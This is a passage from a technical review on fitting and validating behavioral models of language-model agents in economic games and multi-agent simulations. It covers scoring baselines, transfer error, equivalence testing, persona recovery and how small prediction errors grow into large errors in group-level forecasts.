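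The same applies to the maximizer. If it makes a random choice 45% of the time, it predicts 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, and its log loss falls from 2.074 to 0.819. The fitted agent's lead over it shrinks from 1.30 to 0.045. Most of that lead came from allowing for errors at all, which takes one parameter. Abels and colleagues point out that comparisons with their near-deterministic baseline have this problem, and they also test a planner with fitted precision.

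Itkin's baselines for opinion groups differ in the information they use. One uses only an agent's current opinion, its first opinion and the round number. Another adds how many friendly and hostile neighbors the agent has, but not those neighbors' opinions. If a surrogate that uses the neighbors' opinions predicted no better than the second baseline, those opinions would add nothing to its predictions.

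Rules from earlier research make good baselines too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve language models with published results for people. In public goods experiments, people typically start by contributing about half of their points and contribute less over time. When simulated agents followed a simple rule of matching others' cooperation, contributions fell from 48% to 7% over ten rounds. Contributions declined for only one of the eleven language models with complete data. The study used human behavior as its target, but a similar rule could also outperform a carefully fitted utility function when the target is a language model.

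### Scores in a setting without refitting

A modeler who reuses parameters in a new game also needs to know how much accuracy the reuse costs. Andrews and colleagues call the error of a model fitted elsewhere its transfer error, and compare it with two other errors in the new setting:

$$\text{normalized transfer error}=\frac{e_{\text{transferred}}}{e_{\text{best refitted}}},\qquad \text{transfer deterioration}=\frac{e_{\text{transferred}}}{e_{\text{same model refitted}}}$$

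The first ratio, normalized transfer error, compares the transferred model with the best of several candidates fitted to the new data. The second, transfer deterioration, compares it with a refitted version of itself, so it measures how much refitting to the new data would help. A model that predicts equally badly everywhere has little transfer deterioration but a large normalized transfer error.

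Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to data on gambles from 44 groups of subjects. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the normalized transfer error were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. The random forest often transferred well but sometimes failed badly. When all groups had faced the same gambles, the two methods' ranges were nearly identical, so the failures seem to come from new gambles rather than new people. A transfer test that reuses the old scenarios with a new language model could miss this kind of failure.

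With log loss, the ratios can make a large deterioration look small because both errors include the noise floor. If parameters from another game gave a log loss of 0.90 in the token example, that would be only 1.16 times the fitted agent's 0.774, but completeness would fall from 92% to 56%. It is therefore safer to report both the ratio and completeness.

Few studies cover enough games to support predictions about a new one. If $n$ games are drawn at random from some family and the modeler fits on one at a time, the largest transfer error among them is an upper bound on the error for a new game from that family with probability at least $(n-1)/(n+1)$. Abels and colleagues studied three games, which guarantees a probability of only 50%. Guaranteeing 80% requires nine games.

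Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, draws parameters from the range that earlier studies support, rather than fitting them to the data used for scoring, and computes the completeness of the resulting predictions. For gambles over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike results that are worse than they expected, kept 3%. A modeler could similarly use parameters from older language models to make predictions about a new one before collecting any data on it.

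The score depends on how the modeler combines the draws. If one draw gives the recorded action a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, their average log loss is 0.92, which describes a typical draw. If the modeler averages the probabilities first, as Abels and colleagues do, the result is 0.69, the log loss of the combined forecast.

### Scores for whole groups

In a free-running simulation, the simulated history soon diverges from the recorded one, and later simulated choices then have no matching recorded choices to be compared with. Good one-step scores do not guarantee good group forecasts, so group forecasts need separate measures.

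Itkin's main measure is the error in the group's mean path:

$$E=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|\bar m(t)-\hat m(t)\big|$$

where $\bar m(t)$ is the average of some group quantity at time $t$ over the recorded runs and $\hat m(t)$ is its average over the simulated runs. In Itkin's study the quantity is the group's mean opinion. For the lake it could be the stock of fish. The sum leaves out the starting point, where the two agree automatically.

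The mean final stock does not show the spread between runs. Suppose half of the real groups keep a full lake of 100 tons and the other half empty it. A simulation in which every group ends with 50 tons matches the mean but is off by 50 tons for every group.

When each starting point has only one recorded run, absolute error can rank a wrong simulation above a correct one, because it favors the median outcome over the mean. Suppose 70% of real groups end with 100 tons and 30% with none. A correct simulation has a mean of 70 tons, which gives an average absolute error of 42 tons against single runs. A simulation in which no lake ever collapses has an average error of only 30 tons. Itkin discusses this problem and adds a check with squared error, which ranks the two simulations correctly. Averaging several recorded runs before taking the difference also helps.

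The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of final outcomes. It is the average distance by which one would have to shift the simulated outcomes to turn them into the recorded ones, using the shortest possible moves. If $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions of the two sets of outcomes,

$$W_1=\int\big|F(x)-G(x)\big|\,dx$$

In the example where every simulated group ends with 50 tons, the distance is 50 tons. Bin Tareaf divides the distance by the width of the possible range, which makes distances comparable across games.

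Scoring only final outcomes ignores timing, so a lake that empties in month 2 counts the same as one that empties in month 11. Pooling different lakes can also hide errors, because a simulation may predict the right number of collapses but in the wrong lakes. The modeler should therefore compute the distance for each lake and then average the results.

With few recorded runs, even a perfect simulation will have a distance well above zero. If each group is equally likely to end with 0 or 100 tons, four recorded runs will differ from the exact distribution by about 19 tons on average. Itkin's public data contain two to four usable runs per configuration. A modeler can estimate the distance to expect from chance alone by repeatedly drawing four runs from the simulation and measuring how far each draw is from the full set of simulated runs. If the recorded runs are no farther from the simulation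 than these draws usually are, they are not evidence against it, though four runs would reveal only large errors.

### How close is close enough

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, faced this question when they tried to reproduce one simulation inside another. Robert Axelrod's model has villages on a grid that copy cultural traits from their neighbors, more often the more alike they already are. The team rebuilt it within Sugarscape, a larger simulation with its own rules for movement and trade, and compared how many distinct cultural regions remained at the end. They distinguish three standards of agreement:

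- Numerical identity means that both simulations produce exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence means that no statistical test can tell the two sets of results apart.
- Relational equivalence means that both show the same relationships between variables, such as a quantity that falls as the population grows.

Numerical identity cannot be achieved when language models choose at random. Distributional equivalence is the natural standard for a claim about a level, such as a 60% collapse rate, and relational equivalence is enough for a claim about direction.

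The rebuilt model met the second standard in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the grid of 20 by 20 villages, where Axelrod's version averaged 16.25 regions and the Sugarscape version 9.23. Both versions still showed the most surprising result, that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid grows. The team traced the difference to the order in which villages acted. Sugarscape gave each village one turn per round, whereas Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time. After the team changed this, the results on all the grids were indistinguishable.

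Axtell and colleagues were uneasy about their own test because a difference is easier to miss with less data. If 2 of 10 real groups collapse and 6 of 10 simulated ones do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, so a modeler could report "no significant difference" between collapse rates of 20% and 60%.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the simulation differs from the recorded runs by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. Before the runs, the modeler sets $\varepsilon$ to the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. The simulation passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which is the same as passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Having fewer runs widens the interval and makes passing harder. The lake plan uses the same rule with a stricter 95% interval.

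Suppose the margin for the collapse rate is 10 percentage points and the simulation predicts 60%. Even if exactly 60% of the observed groups collapse, the modeler needs at least 65 independent runs to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true rate is 60%, the modeler needs about 205 runs.

The margin of error allowed for a prediction should depend on how the simulation will be used. An error of 10 points would not change the conclusion about a proposed safeguard that is supposed to cut collapses by 40 points, but it could if the safeguard is supposed to cut them by only 5. Bin Tareaf published his margins about three hours before the first run, including one of 10 percentage points for public goods contributions.

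Passing in one round is weak evidence about the rest of the run. In the first round, eight of eleven language models made contributions within Bin Tareaf's margin of the human average, but by the tenth round none did. Seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the start, whereas people contribute less. A modeler who scored only the first round would have accepted most of these models, although they fail even the weaker standard of relational equivalence.

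## Predicting one agent in new scenarios and new games

Abels and colleagues tested the Preference-Behavior Model (PBM) by fitting it to a language model's choices in one setting and predicting that language model's choices in another. They used questionnaire-style choices to predict play in games, play in some scenarios of a game to predict play in others, and play in one game to predict play in a different one. In every game, a single language model played against a scripted partner.

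### The games, the partners and the personas

The three games differ in how much a player gives up by showing restraint. In the public goods game, for each token contributed, the contributor loses between 0.025 and 0.475 tokens in the current round, depending on the scenario, and the partner gains between 0.525 and 0.975. In the collective-risk game, the pair must contribute a total of 5, 10 or 15 tokens. Either player can reach the two lower thresholds alone, but reaching 15 requires both. If they fall short, there is a 10% to 90% chance that each loses between a quarter and all of the tokens they kept.

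In the resource game, each unit of effort earns less as the pair's total effort rises, so even a selfish player can earn more by holding back. Suppose the partner puts in an effort of 4, and the agent earns $10 + 0.2x(14-x)$ tokens for an effort of $x$. The agent earns the most, 19.8 tokens, at an effort of 7, compared with 18 at an effort of 10. The lower effort also raises the partner's earnings from 13.2 to 15.6 tokens, so a selfish agent can look considerate.

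The partner follows a fixed rule stated in the prompt. Some partners play the same number every round, some copy the agent's last move, and some punish a selfish move for one round, then forgive it. The collective-risk game adds a partner who makes up any shortfall the agent left in the previous round, and the resource game adds one who cuts back as the stock runs down. The scenarios also vary the number of rounds, the players' starting earnings, the rate at which each player's earnings convert into tokens, and the size of the environmental effects.

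Abels and colleagues used three open-weight language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played under 24 personas, which are short descriptions of an agent's priorities. In one, the agent cares only about its own material outcome. In another, it cares only about helping both players equally, and in several it wants a larger gap between the players. The descriptions contain no numbers, but all except one correspond to a target in the utility function, such as equal weights on money and the environment. The exception has no priorities, so most comparisons use the other 23 personas. A control condition has no persona. With three games, three models and 25 conditions, the design has 225 fits and about 315,000 planned episodes.

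For the held-out tests, the researchers split each game's 500 scenarios into four parts, as described earlier. They also put scenarios that differed only in environmental stakes into the same part. Otherwise, the training data could have contained near-copies of the test scenarios.

### Elicited preferences underestimated the agents' own payoffs

The elicitation data came from fifteen instruments, ten of which researchers had already used with people. The models divided tokens between themselves and a passive recipient, or chose between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the PBM's utility function, a precision and a lapse rate to these answers. They then predicted choices in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for.

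Without a persona, all three models divided the money weight about equally between themselves and the recipient in the elicitation tasks, but the partner's fitted share of that weight was close to zero in all three games. The environmental weight was also much lower in the games, and close to zero in the resource game for every model. Inequality had little weight in either the tasks or the games.

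These differences can reverse a prediction. In the last round of the earlier public goods example, a selfish agent contributes nothing, but an agent with equal concern for both players should contribute all 10 tokens, because the pair gains 0.5 tokens from each token contributed. For every combination of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than the elicited preferences predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners earned little. Environmental outcomes were also often worse than predicted, but less consistently.

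Poor planning cannot explain a gap in the final round, but other differences between the two settings might. In the elicitation tasks, tokens for the environment go to an organization or pay for retiring emission permits, while in the games the environmental outcome is a score in experimental units. The recipient is passive in the elicitation tasks but is a player with a known rule in the games. A model might give up tokens for a charity but not for a score. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing goals separately from how the prompt presents the outcomes, which would help explain the gap.

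Whatever the cause of the gap, a lake simulation built on the elicited values would probably have overly generous fishers and therefore predict too few collapses.

### Recovering the persona instructions

The researchers can partly check the fitting against the personas, because they know what each agent was supposed to value. The correlation between intended and fitted preferences was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 for elicitation. The table gives average estimates for some of the targets.

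| Parameter | Intended | Fitted to games | Fitted to elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the money weight | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality weight (negative means seeking it) | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money weight | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money weight | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money weight | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environmental weight | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

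The extreme money weights are easy to tell apart, but intended weights of 0.33 and 0.50 gave almost the same estimate in the games. A simulation that raises the weight from 0.33 to 0.50 would therefore model a change that the personas barely produced in the language models.

For the persona that values only the environment, the fitted weight averaged 0.76 but varied widely between games. It was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or the utility function may describe their choices there badly. The estimates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. But if the fitted weights describe real departures from the instructions, they should predict new choices better than the intended weights do.

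### New scenarios of the same game

Abels and colleagues compared the PBM with four restricted versions on the held-out scenarios.

| Restricted version | Preferences | Planning and errors |
|---|---|---|
| Intended planner | Taken from the persona | Full planning, almost no errors |
| Intended planner with fitted precision | Taken from the persona | Full planning, fitted precision |
| Intended preferences with fitted behavior | Taken from the persona | All behavioral parameters fitted |
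| Fitted planner | Fitted | Full planning, almost no errors |

The PBM generally predicted better than the intended planner on every measure. Its advantage over the two versions that combined intended preferences with fitted errors was smaller, but still significant on every measure in all three games. Fitting the preferences therefore improved prediction beyond what fitting errors alone achieved. The fitted planner also predicted worse than the PBM, on all measures according to the paper's results section but only on most according to its conclusion.

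The researchers show the sizes of these gains in plots but not in a table. The gains in log loss need particular care because two of the planners are nearly deterministic. For these planners, one stray token in the last round of the public goods example adds about 400 to the total log loss, so a planner that predicts 169 out of 170 decisions perfectly could score about as badly as uniform guessing.

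Accuracy is more informative here because adding random errors to a planner spreads out its probabilities but doesn't change which action is most probable. When the PBM predicts the right action more often than the intended planner, the improvement has to come mainly from its preferences, its planning or its tendency to repeat actions. The PBM also outperformed the planner with fitted precision, which is a fairer baseline than the near-deterministic planners.

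All four competing models are versions of the PBM, though. The reported results don't include a simple baseline, such as the overall frequency of each action or a rule that usually repeats the last one. This matters because in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, a constant rate predicted held-out choices better than a fitted strategic model. The held-out results are good evidence that the PBM improves on perfect planning, but they don't show that a utility function is needed to predict these choices.

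### From one game to another

The researchers then transferred all the fitted parameters, including those for errors and planning, from each game to the other two. They recomputed the value of each action under the new rules but did not refit any parameters. The benchmark was the near-deterministic planner with the persona's intended preferences. The table gives the results for the 23 personas with targets.

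| Measure | Transferred PBM compared with the intended planner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Equal or better in general, and better in every transfer into the collective-risk game; slightly worse for Qwen into the resource game and for Muse from the resource game to the public goods game |
| Log loss | Better in every transfer |
| Ranked probability score | Better in every transfer |
| Calibration error | Better except from the resource game to the public goods game |
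| Distance between predicted and actual outcomes | Better in every transfer from the collective-risk game, worse in every transfer from the resource game to the public goods game, mixed otherwise |

Most of the log-loss advantage again comes from the near-deterministic benchmark. The accuracy result is more impressive, because the intended planner uses what the persona specifies, while the transferred model uses only how the agent played another game. But better predictions of individual choices did not always make the predicted payoffs and environmental effects more accurate.

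Parameters fitted in the collective-risk game predicted play in each of the other two games better than the remaining game's parameters did, for all three language models and on every measure. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because the collective-risk game resembles both of the others. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and reaching the threshold prevents a loss, much as restraint prevents a collapse in the resource game. Another possibility is that its scenarios separate motives better. Covering a shortfall benefits a selfish player in some scenarios but not in others, and the fits from this game were also the closest to the persona instructions. If so, a modeler who can run calibration in only one game should look for varied incentives as well as similarity to the target.

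The test makes transfer look easier than it might be in a safety simulation. A persona that tells an agent to value only the environment should push its choices in the same direction in any game, so part of what transfers may be the instruction. The transfer scores also leave out the control condition, in which agents had no such instruction, although many simulations will concern agents like these. In that condition, the low weight on the partner's earnings recurred in all three games, but the environmental weight was higher in the collective-risk game than in the resource game.

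The other is that the games share a format. All three have the same eleven actions, use tokens for payoffs and give the environmental effects as numbers. They are also all standard games in the research literature. Zhang and Sarkar designed unfamiliar games for their tests partly because models may have seen the published solutions to familiar ones. The comparison also doesn't include a PBM refitted to the new game, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

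### Do language models have a fixed level of reasoning?

A simpler calibrated agent would have one parameter, a level of strategic reasoning that stays the same in every round. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models behave this way. He tested models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings.

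One test was a guessing game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two thirds of the average. If a level-0 player guesses 50, level 1 guesses 33.3 and level 2 guesses 22.2. Guesses mostly fell as model size increased up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That matches two steps of reasoning from a level-0 guess of 100 rather than 50, since 100 × (2/3)² = 44.44.

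The other test was a ten-round public goods game with groups of four. Human players in the comparison data lowered their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round. The language models' contributions rose slightly on average at each model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and keep using it, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backward from the end.

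Other explanations fit the same behavior. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and a player that matches the others' contributions has little reason to cut its own if theirs are about the same. When Teo stated the others' average contribution, the largest model's contribution changed by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each one-token change in that average. An agent that plans ahead and values everyone's earnings equally would also contribute through the last round, because each token contributed gives the group 1.6 tokens. Teo compared the models with people but did not use the fitted levels to predict behavior in new games, which could have helped separate these explanations.

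*CHBench* has more data on whether levels are stable. It covers six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, playing fifteen games. A model's average strategy hardly changed when it faced different opponents in the same game. But adding the history of earlier rounds to the prompt raised DeepSeek's average level from 0.66 to 1.46, and letting players consult an advisor before moving lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.74 to 0.30. Stability across opponents is therefore weak support for using the same level in a new game or with a different prompt.

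Zhang and Sarkar found that the models' depth of reasoning varied, which is more direct evidence against a fixed level. When the models chose wrongly, they had usually taken the wrong number of reasoning steps rather than miscalculated a best response. A softmax rule may describe such mistakes poorly because it spreads errors according to payoffs. A rule in which the agent sometimes stops a step early might predict them better, and it would be easy to compare the two rules on held-out data from these games.

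Most held-out tests of other behavioral models keep the rules the same. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fits models, written as short programs, to choices in repeated rock-paper-scissors and scores them by two-fold cross-validation, in which each half of the data tests a fit to the other half. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task without an opponent. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the agent samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before naming the biased one. The fitted model has parameters for forgetting and for how closely choices follow the evidence. The researchers scored it on held-out games, which were new draws of the same task.

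Their results also show that a reasoning setting can greatly change the behavior a fit has to reproduce. After 15 rounds without extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 named had on average a 52% probability of being the biased one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%. Parameters fitted to one setting would predict behavior in the other poorly.

### Short games, known partners and one wording

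The games in Abels and colleagues' tests last at most five rounds, and every score is based on predicting only the next step from the real history. Even the outcome measure averages the expected results of single decisions. A small bias in each choice might barely change these scores but still add up over twelve months and empty a simulated lake.

The prompts disclosed the partners' rules, so the tests did not cover unknown or adaptive partners. With such a partner, an agent that contributes nothing because it expects to be exploited would look selfish, and the modeler would then wrongly predict that the agent will be selfish toward a partner it trusts.

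The tests use one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they cannot show how much the fitted parameters depend on phrasing. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers under a narrative description of the rules and on 65% under a bare list of payoffs. A bluffing rate fitted to the first version would have a log loss of about 1.68 on the second, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Claude Haiku bluffed on 58% to 59% under both descriptions. The descriptions differ in more than style, since only the narrative one uses the word "bluff" and gives an example, but a modeler could easily make a change of that size without expecting any effect.

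The order of the options can affect the choices of two of the models that Abels and colleagues used. In a two-action game in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B picked the first-listed action in 78.4% of its immediate answers, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 58.7%. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 may be less sensitive to order than a choice between two letters. Abels and colleagues could test this by rewording the prompts, rerunning the held-out scenarios and checking how well the existing parameters predict the new choices.

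## Predicting what a group of agents will do

The tests on single agents all supplied the real history before each prediction. A group simulation is given only an initial state. It predicts every agent's first action, then uses those predictions to work out the next round. In a free-running simulation like this, an error in one round changes the situation the agents face in the next.

### How a small error grows

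Imagine a large group in which every agent decides, once per round, whether to join a boycott. All agents decide at the same time, and each joins with probability

$$P(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(p-0.5)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that joined in the previous round, and $a$ sets how strongly agents follow the majority. In a large group the chance differences between agents average out, so the next share is simply $P(p)$. Physicists call this kind of calculation a mean-field theory, because it replaces the separate influences on each agent with an average.

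Suppose the real agents have $a = 4.4$, but a modeler estimates a slightly lower value, $a = 3.8$. The real and simulated groups both start with 75% of agents taking part.

| Round | Real share | One-step prediction from the real history | Free-running simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

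The two curves differ by at most about 0.033, and a one-step test would barely detect the difference. At a share of 0.75, the fitted curve has a log loss of 0.564, and the noise floor is 0.562. Yet the free-running simulation drifts to an even split, while three quarters of the real agents keep boycotting.

The reason is the slope of the curve near an even split, which is $a/4$. In the real group, a small lead over 50% grows by a factor of 1.1 each round until the curve flattens and the share settles at about 0.75. In the simulation, the same lead shrinks by a factor of 0.95 each round and dies out. A small lead grows only if $a$ is above 4, and the fitted value is below 4 while the real group's is above it.

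Far from the tipping point, a similar error has little effect. Real agents with $a = 6$ would settle at a share of 0.93, and a simulation with $a = 5.4$ would settle at 0.89. A modeler therefore can't judge a one-step error by its size alone.

Near the tipping point, a modeler also needs high precision. A modeler needs about 1,800 answers from an agent in that one situation to have an 80% chance of telling a probability of 0.75 from 0.72 at the 5% significance level.

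### A limit on the group error

Itkin uses standard results from probability theory to limit how far a group forecast can be off, given the one-step errors. Let $P$ now be the true distribution of complete group histories and $Q$ the simulation's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\|Q)$ measures how much worse $Q$ predicts real histories than $P$ does. If both start from the same initial states, and the simulation draws the agents' choices separately in each round, the divergence is

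$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_P\Big[C_t+\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(P_{it}\|Q_{it})\Big]$$

for $N$ agents and $T$ rounds. The term $D(P_{it}\|Q_{it})$ is the simulation's excess log loss over the noise floor when it predicts agent $i$'s next choice from the real history. $C_t$ measures how far the agents' choices within one round depend on each other beyond what that history explains. If several agents read the same persuasive message, for example, they may all change their minds together, which a simulation that records only opinions would treat as a coincidence.

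For any group quantity $O$, such as the final share taking part, the error in its predicted average then satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[O]-\mathbb{E}_Q[O]\big|\le R\,\sqrt{D(P\|Q)/2}$$

where $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values that $O$ can take.

In the boycott example, $R$ is 1, $C_t$ is zero, and the excess log loss is about 0.0022 per decision. For one agent and one round, the bound is 0.033, close to the actual difference of 0.029. For 100 agents and ten rounds, the divergence adds up over 1,000 decisions and the bound rises to 1.04. A share can't be off by more than 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The actual error after ten rounds is just under 0.15.

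The bound is loose because it has to hold for every group quantity, including the one for which individual errors combine in the worst way. Adding agents raises the bound, although the error in the share barely depends on group size. A better one-step score lowers the bound but does not necessarily lower the error. With real language models, the noise floor and $C_t$ are also usually unknown. The modeler therefore has to let the simulation run freely and compare it with recorded groups.

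### Cascades predicted from one agent's answers

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured a response curve directly instead of fitting a formula. The researchers built social networks of 1,000 agents, all run by the small open-weight model Mistral 7B, and studied how four political posts spread. A few randomly chosen agents shared a post at the start. Each of the other agents was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and asked whether it would share it too. An agent that declined was asked again whenever that number rose.

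Two of the three kinds of network were random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155.

To measure the curve, Baumann and Starnini described a situation to the model 200 times and counted how often it agreed to share. They did this for every number $m$ of sharing contacts and nearly every total number $k$ of contacts up to 155. The result is a table of probabilities $f(m,k)$ for each post. Since an agent gets a new chance with each additional sharing contact, the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is

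$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-f(j,k)\big)$$

If an agent shares with probability 0.1 at the first contact, 0.2 at the second and 0.5 at the third, it has a 64% chance of having shared after all three.

A mean-field calculation then predicts the cascade. Let $q$ be the probability that a contact is sharing the post when the cascade ends. It has to satisfy

$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k\,A(k,q)$$

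where $\rho_0$ is the share of agents that start the cascade, and $w_k$ is the probability that a contact has $k$ contacts of its own. $A(k,q)$ is the average of $F(m,k)$ over the number of that contact's other $k-1$ contacts who are sharing. The cascade grows from the initial sharers and stops at the smallest $q$ that solves the equation, which also gives its final size.

These predictions closely matched the full language-model simulations on all three networks, including the number of initial sharers needed to reach half of the agents. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

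Baumann and Starnini point out that the agreement is expected. Their agents have no memory, so each decision depends only on the post, $m$ and $k$, and the table covers all three. The agreement confirms that the measurement and the theory work, but not that a utility function or any other short formula could replace the table.

Failures are more informative when the curve is missing an input. The fraction of contacts who had acted did not determine how Mistral's agents responded, although models of contagion often assume that people respond to this fraction. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post also shared it with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared the post, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

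Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves into one that depended only on the fraction. On the network with hubs, this curve predicted that an initial share of at most 1% was enough for a cascade to reach half of the agents. With the full table, the required share was between 4% and 13%. The averaged curve was wrong because it gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the network but supplied 94% of the weight, so the curve mostly reflected the behavior of hubs but was applied to every agent.

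Better weights reduced the prediction error on average but didn't eliminate it. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, the unweighted average mispredicted the final size of a cascade by a mean of 14 percentage points. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents had that many reduced the error to 9 points, and weighting it by how often a cascade reached those agents reduced the error to 7.6. In three combinations, both weightings made the prediction worse.

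The averaged curve usually predicted too much spread, but for a post about gun rights on the sparsest network, it missed a cascade that reached most agents. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared that post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, while the averaged curve predicted 45%. No correction calculated from the network alone could fix both kinds of error.

Measuring the curve in one large group also failed. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts sharing a post, every post spread through every network, even from the smallest initial fraction of sharers they tried. The posts hardly spread when they matched agents by the number of contacts sharing instead.

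Their theory also shows where measurement errors matter most. To first order, the effect of a small error on $q$ grows by a factor of

$$\chi=\frac{1}{1-G'}$$

where $G'$ is the average number of further agents that one extra sharer brings in. At $G' = 0.5$ the error doubles, and at $G' = 0.9$ it grows tenfold. With 200 answers per situation, the standard error of a measured probability can reach 0.035, about as large as the gap that changed the outcome of the boycott. Errors in different situations partly cancel, but sampling error may still explain some of the early spread of the police post.

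### Group size and memory

The boycott curve is close to what real language models do in some settings. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which of two opinions they wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, and the agents had no memory. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion approximately followed

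$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m)+1\big]$$

where $m$ is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. This is the boycott curve with $a = 4\beta$, so the tipping point lies at $\beta = 1$.

A group above the tipping point develops a majority, but it may never become unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a group of $N$ agents reaches full agreement quickly only if $\beta$ is above about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below this threshold, full agreement requires a rare run of chance events, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

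The value of $\beta$ also varies within a single language model, and for most models it fell as the list of opinions grew longer. Llama 3 70B stopped reaching agreement quickly in groups of more than about 30, GPT-4o in groups of more than about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of more than about 1,000. These models are now old, but a curve measured in a group of 20 could still predict quick agreement in a group of 200 that in practice stays divided.

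The names of the options also mattered. Even with letters, models often preferred one name to the other, so the researchers swapped the names at random between decisions. With "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was too strong for swapping to work, and the formula no longer fitted. A curve measured with neutral labels may therefore not apply to a real yes-or-no decision.

If agents remember what happened to them, the current state of the group is no longer enough to predict their choices. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both players' words.

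With two words there are 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers read the probabilities of the two words directly from the language model's output and stored them. They could then simulate very large populations without further calls to the model, and these simulations agreed closely with runs that did call it. For an infinitely large population, they derived the equation

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_{i,j}x_i\,x_j\,P_k(i,j)$$

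where $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$.

The equation predicts simulated populations well only above a certain size. In small groups, a word that gains an early lead by chance can win even if the agents' responses slightly favor the other word. As the group grows, chance matters less, and eventually every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The size at which this happens ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

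An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, did not reliably predict which word a population would settle on. Single agents from four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Flint and colleagues also tried a simpler model in which each agent has a fixed preference that doesn't change with what it remembers. Its predictions were closest for Phi, but even there they were far off for five of the eleven word pairs, so the measurement had to include the agents' memories.

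### Learning the rule from recorded groups

When agents exchange written messages, nobody can measure how they would respond to every possible situation. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a rule to the recorded behavior of groups. In most of their runs, 32 agents with different personas discussed a math problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent received messages from its neighbors in a network and knew whether each sender was friendly or unfriendly. After every round, it chose one of two opinions, coded as +1 and −1.

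The fitted rule resembles a standard physics model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors. In a simplified but equivalent form, an agent's next opinion is +1 with probability

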